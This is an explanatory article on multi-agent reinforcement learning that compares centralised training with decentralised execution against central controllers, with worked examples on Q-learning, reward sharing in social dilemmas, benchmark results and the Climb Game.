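# Centralised training with decentralised execution versus global coordination in multi-agent reinforcement learning: when shared decision-making helps and when it hurts

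## What a global Q-network is and how it differs from centralised training

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or traffic signals at neighbouring junctions, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The system's designer must decide whether each agent chooses its own action or one controller chooses for all of them. A global Q-network is a neural network that estimates how good each combination of the agents' actions is, so it can act as that controller. It can also be used only during training, to help the agents learn. Most current methods take this second approach, called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which training uses all the agents' information but each agent then acts only on what it observes itself. Both approaches use a network that takes in all the agents' information during training, which is probably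 why people confuse them.

### Q-learning with one agent

A single reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$, and arrives in a new state $s'$. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Future rewards are usually weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^3$.

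The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the total discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent with the true Q-function has no planning left to do, since the best action in any state is the one with the highest value. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan set out in 1992, estimates these values from experience. After every step it adjusts one entry in a table:

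$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value in the next state, discounted by $\gamma$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the difference to add to the old estimate. For example, if the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the highest next value is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the new estimate is 10 and the difference is 6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry moves from 4 to 4.6. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains that, for one agent in a fully observable environment, this procedure converges to the correct values under mild conditions (enough exploration and a learning rate that falls over time).

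A table needs an entry for every state-action pair, which is impractical when the state is a camera image. Deep Q-networks (Mnih et al., 2015) replace the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value for every action at once, so one pass is enough to find the maximum. Training minimises the square of the same gap. Two additions stabilise training. A replay buffer stores past steps, which are sampled at random for training. A target network, an older copy of the main one, supplies the next-state values so that they don't shift with every update to the main network. An agent that cannot see the whole state uses its history $h$ of past actions and observations instead, usually with a recurrent layer that condenses the history as it grows.

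### Several agents in one environment

With $N$ agents, the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, the actions all agents take at one time step. The usual model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists its five parts: the number of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N, s')$ for each agent $i$.

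The subscript on the reward matters because, even in the same environment, the best strategy can change when each agent has its own reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that gather resources, with a small penalty for every time step. If both receive the same reward whenever either collects something, the best plan is to split the field and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for what it collects itself, an agent can do better by first taking the resources nearest its partner and leaving those nearest itself for later, even though the whole job then takes longer. With a shared reward there is one obvious joint Q-function, $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, which gives the expected future reward of each joint action in each situation. With individual rewards there is one such function per agent, so building a single global Q-network requires deciding how to combine the agents' rewards.

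A smaller example will be useful from here on. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, mention two robots that cooperate to push a box, where every moment they spend communicating is a moment they could have spent pushing. Put some invented numbers on it. Each robot can push or wait. If both push, the box moves and the team earns 10. If only one pushes, its wheels spin and the team loses 2. If both wait, nothing happens. For a single attempt the joint Q-function is then just four numbers:

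| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 pushes | 10 | −2 |
| Robot 1 waits | −2 | 0 |

So far this is a Markov game with a shared reward and nothing hidden. If debris sometimes blocks one side of the box, a robot on a blocked side cannot push, and each robot's sensor covers only its own side, the problem becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This model has a single reward for the whole team, and adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations. A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent, each mapping that agent's own history to an action.

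Dec-POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly. A robot with two actions and two possible sensor readings, planning three decisions ahead, must choose an action for each of 7 possible histories. That gives $2^7 = 128$ possible policies per robot and 16,384 pairs of policies for two robots. With a fourth decision, there are more than a billion pairs. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the general problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents, so an exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. A single controller that receives both robots' readings faces a problem in an easier class, PSPACE. It has more policies to search, but it can summarise everything observed so far as one probability distribution over states, whereas two robots with different readings have no common summary to plan from.

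### What goes wrong when each agent learns alone

In the simplest approach, each agent runs its own Q-learning and treats the other agents as part of the environment. These agents are called independent learners, and they face two difficulties.

One is that each learner's environment shifts as the others learn, a problem called non-stationarity. In the box example with both sides clear, if robot 2 pushes with probability $p$, robot 1 will learn that pushing is worth $10p - 2(1-p) = 12p - 2$ and that waiting is worth $-2p$. Early in training, robot 2 might push one time in ten. Pushing then averages −0.8 and waiting −0.2, so robot 1 learns to wait. Had robot 2 pushed half the time, pushing would have averaged 4 with the same box. Since robot 2 learns from robot 1 in the same way, two robots that rarely push at first can teach each other to wait permanently, even though pushing together would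 earn 10. More generally, Amato explains that an independent learner estimates the value of its action averaged over whatever the other agents did during training. When they change, the average is out of date, and the convergence guarantee for single-agent Q-learning no longer applies. Amato says it is an open question which assumptions would restore convergence and what the agents would converge to.

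In competitive games, the shifting can go on indefinitely. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the perfect answer to an opponent that always plays rock, until the opponent learns to play something else.

The other difficulty is credit assignment. A team reward does not identify who earned it. In another example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect resources on a grid and share every point. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it, which is a mistake. At that same moment agent B picks one up elsewhere, and the team scores +1. A's learning rule receives a positive reward right after a bad move and so strengthens the bad move. The more agents there are, the weaker the link between any one agent's action and the number it gets back. (A single agent already has a version of this problem in time, since a chess player who wins learns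 nothing directly about which of forty moves won the game. The team version comes on top of it.)

A joint Q-function helps with both non-stationarity and credit assignment. The entry for "both push" is 10 however often robot 2 pushes, because robot 2's action is now an input rather than part of the environment. Credit can be worked out by comparing entries. When robot 2 pushes, switching robot 1 from "wait" to "push" raises the value from −2 to 10, so robot 1's push contributed 12. In longer tasks a joint Q-function helps only partly, because the value of a joint action also depends on what the agents do later, which keeps changing during training. Maisonhaute and colleagues write that shared information tends to reduce non-stationarity, and that whether it eases credit assignment depends on what the agents share. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents,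 so $N$ agents with ten actions each have $10^N$ joint actions.

### Who has which information, and when

The three standard arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what information is available at each stage. To compare them this way, Amato separates the learning algorithm from the agent. Only the algorithm needs the reward. A trained agent picks its actions from what it has observed, so it can run in settings that provide no reward.

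| Arrangement | Available to the learning algorithm in training | Available for choosing an action at run time | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training and execution | One agent's own history, actions and observations, plus the reward | That agent's own history | Each agent |
| CTDE | All agents' histories, actions and observations, plus the reward and possibly the true state | The agent's own history | Each agent |
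| Central training and central execution (CTCE) | All agents' histories, actions and observations, plus the reward | All agents' histories | One controller |

CTDE and CTCE are essentially alike in training. At run time, a CTDE agent is in the same position as an independent learner. The choice between CTDE and global coordination is therefore about execution. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position*, writing that such methods share central training and "differ only in what survives to execution".

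The box example shows why more training cannot make up for acting separately. Suppose each side of the box is clear half the time, independently of the other. A controller that reads both sensors orders a push only when both sides are clear, a quarter of the time, and averages 2.5 per attempt. Robots that act separately can do no better than to push whenever their own side is clear. They also earn 10 a quarter of the time, but half the time one of them pushes alone, which lowers the average to 1.5. Even training with perfect information does not remove that loss, because robot 1 still lacks robot 2's reading when it acts. If each side is clear nine times in ten, the averages are 8.1 and 7.74, and most people would accept that difference to avoid needing a radio link.

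There is no gap when every agent in a cooperative task sees the full state, because each agent can look up its own part of the joint action that a central plan assigns to that state. Amato points this out for the fully observable version of the Dec-POMDP. The agents do need copies of the same plan. If each agent has learned its own values, they can still fail to coordinate when two joint actions are equally good and the agents choose their parts from different ones.

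CTDE needs a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, where central information is readily available. Agents that have to learn during deployment, without this phase, must use independent learning. CTCE needs fast and reliable communication at every step for as long as the system runs.

The labels are not a reliable guide to how a method works. According to Amato, nobody has formally defined CTDE, and Amato applies the term to any method that uses information or coordination during learning that agents lack when they act. This includes agents that train one shared network on their pooled experience, which many researchers classify as independent learning. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a method from 2022, generates the agents' actions one after another, conditioning each on every agent's observations and the actions already chosen. Papers often describe it as CTDE, but Amato notes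 that it requires central execution. The term "joint-action learner" is also ambiguous. Maisonhaute and colleagues find that some papers use it for agents that consider joint actions but still decide for themselves, while at least one uses it for a single central controller. It is safer to classify a method by what each agent receives when it acts.

### Three jobs for a global Q-network

A global Q-network can, to begin with, choose the joint action. The learning rule is the one for a single agent with $\mathbf{a}$ written in place of $a$:

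$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q(s,\mathbf{a})\,\big]$$

At run time the controller picks the joint action with the highest value, and each agent carries out its part. If no single agent sees the whole state, the combined histories of all agents replace $s$. This is full global coordination, and the difficulty is computing the maximum. Six agents with ten actions each have a million joint actions, and the rule as written compares all of them at every update and every decision.

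A global Q-network can instead be used only to guide training. *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization* (2019) gives an example. Each traffic signal always acts on its own value function, which is based on local observations. Training also fits a global Q-function to the whole network's reward and uses it to shape what the individual signals learn. The global function never selects an action. Even its own updates take the next joint action to be whatever each signal would choose for itself, which avoids searching all combinations. For eight junctions with four signal phases each, this means looking up 32 individual values instead of comparing 65,536 joint actions.

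The saving changes what the Q-value means. A Q-function that maximises over joint actions estimates how well the team could do, while the traffic-signal version estimates how well the team will do if all agents keep their current policies. Both are called global Q-functions, but only the first is meant to identify the best joint action. CTDE has other ways to use a central value in training, mainly value factorisation, which builds the joint Q-function from one value function per agent, and central critics, which score the actions of separately acting policies.

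The remaining job, which lies between the two, is to send occasional signals to agents that otherwise act for themselves. Lee and colleagues call this centralised training with mixed execution. A coordinator observes the state of the whole team and occasionally gives each agent a role or a sub-goal, and the agent chooses its own movements from its local observations and the latest signal. They describe the coordinator as a policy trained to raise the team's reward. One way to build it would be with a Q-network that estimates the value of combinations of signals, rather than combinations of actions as the controller's network does. Without the signals, the arrangement is plain CTDE, and it becomes CTCE only if the coordinator sends signals at every step and each signal is itself an action.

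### Where centralised training with decentralised execution came from

The idea behind CTDE is much older than the learning methods. Amato traces it to the theory of team decisions (Marschak, 1955; Radner, 1962), where one finds a solution for the whole team and then gives each member a part of it. Bernstein and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2000, brought this approach to artificial intelligence along with the Dec-POMDP. Their stated focus was "centralized planning for distributed agents", which has the same structure as CTDE but uses planning instead of learning. A planner with the complete model computes all the local policies, and the agents carry them out using only their own sensors.

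Accounts differ on when CTDE began. Maisonhaute and colleagues credit Kraemer and Banerjee (2016) with the first instance, while Lee and colleagues trace it to work on Dec-POMDPs by Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis in 2008. They disagree mostly about whether planning methods count as CTDE. The methods that made CTDE popular appeared from 2017, after deep Q-networks, with value decomposition networks from Sunehag and colleagues and a central-critic method from Lowe and colleagues. Amato observes that these methods used neural networks from the start, whereas researchers first developed independent and central learning with tables and later extended them to neural networks.

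Lee and colleagues argue that CTDE then became the default through habit. The Dec-POMDP makes execution decentralised by definition, which suited robots that could not talk to each other. Over time, people came to take this assumption for granted and applied it even to systems whose operators monitor everything centrally. The standard benchmarks, with their short episodes and fixed objectives, did little to expose the problem. Lee and colleagues favour coordinators, so their account may be one-sided, but they concede that there were sensible reasons to avoid a coordinator, since it adds overhead, delay and another point of failure.

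## Deciding whose rewards the shared value should count

When agents earn separate rewards, the simplest way to combine them into one shared value is to add them up. This changes the agents' goals in some tasks but not in others. A designer can tell which case applies by checking the payoffs before building any network.

### Sorting the task by its payoffs

The first step is to list in a table what each agent earns from each joint action. If one joint action is best for every agent, the task is one of common interest. The box-pushing task is an example, because both robots get their highest reward, 10, when both push. Adding their rewards together doubles every entry in the table, so the best joint action doesn't change.

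Suppose instead that two delivery robots must meet at a loading dock to hand over a parcel. Meeting at the north dock earns robot 1 three points and robot 2 two points. At the south dock these rewards are reversed, and if the robots miss each other, both earn nothing. This is coordination with conflicting preferences. Neither robot gains by going elsewhere once the other has committed to a dock, so either agreement would hold, but each robot prefers a different one. Adding the rewards doesn't determine which dock to choose, since both total five points. A controller can break the tie, but one robot will get the smaller reward either way.

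In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The standard two-agent case is the prisoner's dilemma. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines it with four payoffs: $R$ for each agent when both cooperate, $P$ for each when both defect, $T$ for an agent that defects against a cooperator, and $S$ for that cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if $T > R > P \ge S$ and $2R > T + S$. The last condition ensures that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

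The usual example with more agents is a public goods game. Four agents can each put one unit into a pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own unit, so each agent does better by keeping it, yet each earns a net 1 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. Changing only the multiplier can change the type of task. If the pot were multiplied by five, each contributor would get back 1.25 from its own unit, so it would do better by contributing.

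In longer tasks, cooperating is a whole policy and there is no payoff table to read. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a set of nine simulated environments for studying social dilemmas, use a graph called a Schelling diagram. It plots the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other agents that cooperate. Their environments include one where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. They count a task as a dilemma if it meets three conditions:

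- Agents earn more when all cooperate than when all defect.
- A cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The public goods game has both fear and greed. The box task meets these conditions through fear alone, because a robot does better to wait if its partner waits. If its partner pushes, it does better to push, so each robot only needs to expect the other to cooperate. Greed is harder to deal with, since an agent gains by defecting even when everyone else cooperates.

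### A prisoner's dilemma with separate and joint learners

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, study two independent Q-learners with these payoffs (agent 1's first):

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-shot game, no future rounds count. If agent 2 cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ to agent 1 and defecting is worth $5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1$, so defecting is always worth $p + 1$ more. Two learners that begin by cooperating half the time will value cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3, so both defect more. By the time each cooperates one time in ten, the values are 0.3 and 1.4. They end up almost always defecting and earn about 1 each. No starting point leads them to cooperate, whereas in the box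 task a lucky start could lead separate learners to the good outcome.

A global Q-network trained on the summed reward learns a value of 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. A controller that picks the action with the highest value therefore selects mutual cooperation, and each agent earns 3. This depends on $2R > T + S$. If defecting against a cooperator earned 7, the highest sum would be 7, and the controller would have one agent exploit the other every time. A later section examines this kind of loss.

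The drift to defection is less certain when the game repeats. Goll and colleagues found that independent learners can appear to cooperate stably for long periods. Each learner updates only the value of the action it just took, so its estimate for a rarely used action can stay out of date. Their model shows that this cooperation is temporary, and that a high discount factor can make the agents' behaviour oscillate indefinitely. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports a similar pattern for learners that do not remember earlier rounds. With little exploration and a low learning rate, these learners eventually reached mutual defection even when the reward for defecting was only 7% higher.

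Other Q-learners keep cooperating. Zheng and colleagues describe pairs that give weight to past experience and future rewards, and learn to repeat an action after a good result and switch after a bad one. According to *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), Galla showed in 2011 that randomness can also make play cycle between cooperation and defection when agents choose among always cooperating, always defecting and copying the partner's last move. So before assuming that separate agents will defect, a designer should check whether they meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before.

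### Why this is a change of objective

The improvement from 1 to 3 doesn't require a controller. Two independent learners can also achieve it if each receives the summed reward. If agent 2 cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is then worth $6p + 5(1-p) = 5 + p$ to agent 1, and defecting is worth $5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p$. Cooperating is better for every $p$, so both learn to cooperate.

| | Agents choose separately | One controller chooses |
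|---|---|---|
| Own rewards | Both defect and earn 1 each | No single objective; if only agent 1's reward counts, the payoffs are 5 and 0 |
| Summed rewards | Both cooperate and earn 3 each | Both cooperate and earn 3 each |

In this example, all of the improvement comes from the reward. In the box task, by contrast, the reward is shared from the start, so if separate learners get stuck waiting and a joint learner does not, the difference comes from how they learn and decide.

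The distinction also matters after training. If the two agents work for different companies, each company would still prefer its agent to defect, because the underlying payoffs have not changed. A company that replaced its cooperating agent with a defecting one would earn 5 while the other earned nothing. Summing rewards makes sense when one owner receives the total, but several owners would have to agree to it and have some way to enforce the agreement.

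### Private, integrated and team rewards

The choice is not limited to counting only an agent's own payoff or counting everyone's equally. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, separate the payoff $\pi_i$ that the environment gives agent $i$ from the reward $R_i$ that the agent learns from. They define three settings for $n$ agents:

$$R_i^{\text{private}} = \pi_i$$

$$R_i^{\text{integrated}} = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

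$$R_i^{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j$$

The weight $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is how much agent $i$ counts agent $j$'s payoff relative to its own. In some of their environments, the integrated reward also includes a term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity. Pant and Yu call the last setting cooperative. It uses the mean where the earlier example used the sum, which makes the numbers smaller but doesn't change which joint action scores highest.

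In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both agents use the same weight $D$. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives $3 + 3D$ and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better once $D$ exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives $5D$ and defecting gives $1 + D$, so cooperating is better once $D$ exceeds 1/4. A weight between these thresholds, such as 1/2, replaces the dilemma with a different conflict, in which each agent's best action is the opposite of its partner's and each would rather the partner be the one to cooperate.

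Unequal weights can leave one agent exploited. For the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels, Pant and Yu estimate that Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff was 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's was 0.64, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories. The prisoner's dilemma is not a model of that venture, but it shows how such weights can lead to exploitation. The agent with a weight of 0.86 always cooperates. The other values cooperating at 4.92 and defecting at 5, so it defects.

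Another way to share is for agents to exchange part of their rewards. In a version that Guo and colleagues tested, each agent keeps a proportion $s$ of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $s = 1$ is the private reward and $s = 1/n$ is the team reward. In the same prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is always better if each agent keeps less than 60% of its reward, so the agents don't have to share equally. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls this threshold the game's self-interest level. In one three-agent prisoner's dilemma, the level is 3/5 when each agent splits its transfers equally among the others, and 3/4 when agents can choose who receives their transfers. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the idea to tasks with many steps,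 where agents commit in advance to exchanging a fixed proportion of their rewards.

Guo and colleagues note that keeping as much private reward as possible preserves each agent's individual signal, which makes credit assignment easier. None of these formulas protects the agent with the lowest payoff, but the fair objectives discussed later do.

### Three reward settings in Coopetition-Gym

Pant and Yu built Coopetition-Gym to find out whether the ranking of algorithms depends on the reward. It has 20 environments, in which two to six agents repeatedly choose how much to cooperate, for 40 to 200 steps. There are five environments in each of four classes:

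- **Interdependence:** fixed links connect the agents' payoffs, as between an app platform and its developers.
- **Trust:** each agent's trust in its partner depends on how the partner behaves, and falls three times as fast as it rises.
- **Collective action:** agents contribute to a team's output and build up loyalty by contributing steadily.
- **Reciprocity:** an agent's reward depends partly on whether its partners are cooperating more or less than they recently did.

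Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms, seven independent and nine CTDE, under all three reward settings with seven random seeds (repeat runs with different random choices). For the main comparison, they added runs to reach at least ten seeds. None of the 16 uses a central controller at run time, so the results apply to shared training and not to central execution.

With the integrated reward, CTDE led in two classes and independent learning in the other two. The table gives the best algorithm of each kind with its average return. A positive difference means independent learning had the higher return.

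| Class | Best CTDE | Best independent | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX, 69,630 | ISAC, 65,551 | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | COMA, 60,792 | ISAC, 65,368 | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | MASAC, 1,138,192 | ISAC, 1,272,467 | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA, 125,819 | ISAC, 122,208 | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

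QMIX uses value factorisation, while COMA and MASAC use central critics. ISAC gives each agent its own policy and critics, and rewards it for keeping its actions varied. The interval for reciprocity includes zero, so the data don't show which approach is better there. The other differences are small compared with the variation between runs and environments, at under 0.2 standard deviations in every class.

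Pant and Yu suggest that a central critic helps when agents have to coordinate and the links between their payoffs stay fixed. Where the agents' own actions change trust or loyalty, the critic's estimates keep shifting during training, and an independent learner may do better by following its local reward. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. An earlier passage in their report contradicts the table by putting collective action on the CTDE side and reciprocity on the independent side. The passage explains that split in much the same way, so the explanation is not strong evidence for either version.

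The numbers also have problems. The returns listed for interdependence differ by 5.9%, not 4.8%. An appendix lists MASAC's return for collective action as 1,193,689, which would reduce independent learning's lead there to about 6.6%. One environment, modelled on the Apache web server project, accounts for 87% of ISAC's total return in that class, although independent learning led in four of the five environments.

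A bigger concern is that the best CTDE and best independent algorithms often use different learning methods. Comparing related algorithms gives different results, which vary by pair. ISAC beat MASAC, its counterpart with a central critic, in all four classes. But MAPPO, which also has a central critic, beat its independent counterpart IPPO in the interdependence, collective-action and reciprocity classes. In the interdependence class, MAPPO scored 37,480 and IPPO scored 13,489, which was worse than random play and suggests that the fixed training settings suited some algorithms badly. These paired comparisons are also imperfect because ISAC and IPPO ran on a different software library from MASAC and MAPPO.

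Comparing reward settings is more informative, because the environments stay the same. In the environment based on Apple's App Store, independent learning led by 8.1% with private rewards, but CTDE led by 1.7% with integrated rewards and by 3.5% with team rewards. The leader changed between private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 environments, nine of them from independent learning to CTDE. An algorithm that won under one reward setting may therefore be the wrong choice under another.

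The reward can also affect whether training works. In the Apache environment, each of three CTDE algorithms produced invalid numbers in all 13 of its runs under integrated rewards and all 13 under team rewards, whereas 35 of the 39 runs under private rewards succeeded. Pant and Yu then ran 135 shorter tests, and all failed, including those with private rewards, so the reward cannot be the only cause. They describe their findings as illustrative and leave fuller analysis to later work.

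### Separating shared rewards from shared decisions

Many comparisons change the reward and the learning method at once. For example, in *Quantum Frog*, Mankarious (2026) trained two frogs to cross an 8×8 grid of traffic, with success requiring both to get across. Two independent deep Q-learners, each with its own reward, succeeded 43.0% of the time with one car on the grid. MAPPO, trained on the sum of the two rewards with one central critic, succeeded 75.0% of the time. With two cars, the success rates were 24.4% and 58.5%.

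This 32-point difference could come from the summed reward, the different algorithm, the shared critic or the training conditions. The independent learners trained for 200,000 steps with two slow cars, while MAPPO trained for 300,000 steps with four cars at mixed speeds. The information available to the critic is perhaps the least likely explanation, because both frogs already observe the whole grid and the critic receives nothing more. It is also unclear why the summed reward would matter much, since a frog has little to gain from its partner being hit.

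Mankarious concludes that central training mainly makes learning more reliable. The four independent runs ranged from 10.5% to 79.0%, whereas all four MAPPO runs gave the same result. The best independent run did slightly better than MAPPO, which fits that reading. But the experiment can't show which of the changes made training reliable. MAPPO also seems to have fallen far short of the best possible result, since a single frog trained alone crossed 95.2% of the time with one car, and two such frogs would both succeed about 91% of the time if their risks were independent.

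The missing control is a pair of independent learners given the team reward, with the same algorithm and training conditions as the pair given separate rewards. A full set of comparisons changes one thing at a time:

| Keep the same | Change | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Own reward to team reward | The new objective |
| Team reward and learning method | Independent learning to CTDE | Shared information in training |
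| Team reward | CTDE to one controller | Joint decisions at run time |

Guo and colleagues ran most of this in *SocialJax*. They trained MAPPO, IPPO with individual rewards, and IPPO with a common reward, and found higher returns with the common reward. A predator-prey study covered later also includes the control.

If independent learners trained on the team reward match the joint system, shared rewards are enough and the task may not need a controller. If they fall short, the reason may be credit assignment under the team reward rather than a need for joint decisions, so the CTDE comparison comes before the comparison with a controller.

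All the systems should also be scored on the same underlying payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation scores 3 per agent with private rewards and 6 with summed rewards, although the agents do the same thing. Guo and colleagues also measure behaviour directly, for example by counting the river tiles the agents clean.

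## Building a controller that chooses every agent's action

Once the team has a single reward, a controller can learn to choose joint actions with ordinary Q-learning, as if the team were one agent with a very long list of actions. This works well on small problems and has a convergence guarantee that independent learners lack. But the list grows so quickly with the number of agents that a controller for more than a handful needs a way to avoid searching all of it.

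### Joint Q-learning step by step

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) trained a joint Q-network to maintain a system of four deteriorating components. At each step the controller can leave each component alone, repair it or inspect it, which makes $3^4 = 81$ joint actions. The network's 12 inputs are the probabilities that each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and 81 outputs, each giving the value of one joint action, such as "repair component 1, inspect component 3 and leave the other two alone".

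Training repeats these steps:

1. The controller gathers all the agents' information into one input.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of the 81 joint actions at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest output. Here $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first 10,000 of 50,000 episodes.
3. Each agent carries out its part. The controller stores the state, joint action, team reward and next state in a replay buffer, which keeps the latest 20,000 steps.
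4. The controller draws 64 stored steps at random and computes a target for each:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}\big(s',\, \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}')\big)$$

5. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce $(y - Q(s,\mathbf{a}))^2$ for the joint action that the team took. The other 80 outputs get no target from that step.
6. Every 100 episodes it replaces the target network, $Q_{\text{old}}$, with a fresh copy of the main one.

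In step 4, the main network picks the next joint action and the older copy scores it. If one network did both jobs, it would tend to pick actions whose values it had overestimated, and those overestimates would carry over into the training targets. After training, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the controller always takes the joint action with the highest estimated value.

In step 2, the controller randomises the whole team's action together, which matters when a good outcome requires several agents to change at once. With two agents, three actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it tries each joint action at least 1.1% of the time (0.1/9). If each agent decided separately when to explore, a joint action in which both depart from their currently preferred actions would come up only 0.11% of the time, or $(0.1/3)^2$.

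### Why a table of joint values converges

A cooperative task with a visible state and a single team reward is a single-agent problem. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) converts it by keeping the states, transitions, rewards and discount factor the same and treating each combination of the agents' actions as one action. The convergence proof for Q-learning works for any finite set of actions, so it also covers these combined actions.

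The proof relies on a property that Anand and Qu (2024) describe in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*. Imagine updating the whole table at once, replacing every entry with the expected reward plus the discounted best value in the next state. If two tables differ by at most 10 in any entry and $\gamma$ is 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after one update, 8.1 after two, and less than 0.1 after 44. All starting tables therefore approach the same final table, which contains the true joint Q-function. Q-learning makes a noisy version of this update, one entry at a time, and it converges if four conditions hold:

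- The state includes everything that affects the next state and reward, and the environment's rules stay fixed.
- The learner keeps trying every joint action in every state, without limit.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit satisfies this.
- Rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1.

Independent learners break the first condition because each agent's expected rewards change as the others learn. Freezing all but one agent fixes this, but the one still learning finds only the best response to those particular partners. If the agents take turns learning while the others stay frozen, they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its action alone. This equilibrium can be far from the best joint action. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents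 earn 5, 10 or 20 for matching on action A, B or C, and lose 20 if they don't match. Agents that start by choosing A 60% of the time settle on A and earn 5, whether they learn simultaneously or in turn.

The joint learner's guarantee covers tabular learning but not a neural network trained on the same targets. It also doesn't cover how long learning takes, which depends heavily on the number of joint actions to try.

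### The Climb Game

Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced a small game in 1998 that shows how separate learners can miss the best joint action. Both agents receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
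| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

An independent learner sees only its own action and the reward, so early in training it learns the average of a row or column. Against a partner that chooses at random, the averages are:

| Action | Average for agent 1 | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| B | −7.67 | −5.67 |
| C | 3.67 | 1.67 |

Both agents move to C and the team earns 5. With agent 1 on C, agent 2 can earn the team 0, 6 or 5 by playing A, B or C, so it switches to B and the team earns 6. With agent 2 on B, the same actions by agent 1 would earn −30, 7 or 6, so it also switches to B and the team earns 7. The agents then stop, because neither can raise the reward by moving alone. A move to A by either agent would lose the team 30, and a move to C would earn 6 if agent 1 made it or 0 if agent 2 did.

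Exploration can delay these moves. Suppose each agent chooses at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays its preferred action. When agent 1 mostly plays C, agent 2 values B at $6 - 11.67\varepsilon$ and C at $5 - 3.33\varepsilon$, so it moves to B only once $\varepsilon$ is below 12%. Agent 1 follows only once $\varepsilon$ is below about 8%, because until then the risk that agent 2 explores A makes B worth less than C. Reaching the payoff of 11 is much harder, because if agent 2 mixes A and B, agent 1 prefers A only when agent 2 plays A more than 77% of the time.

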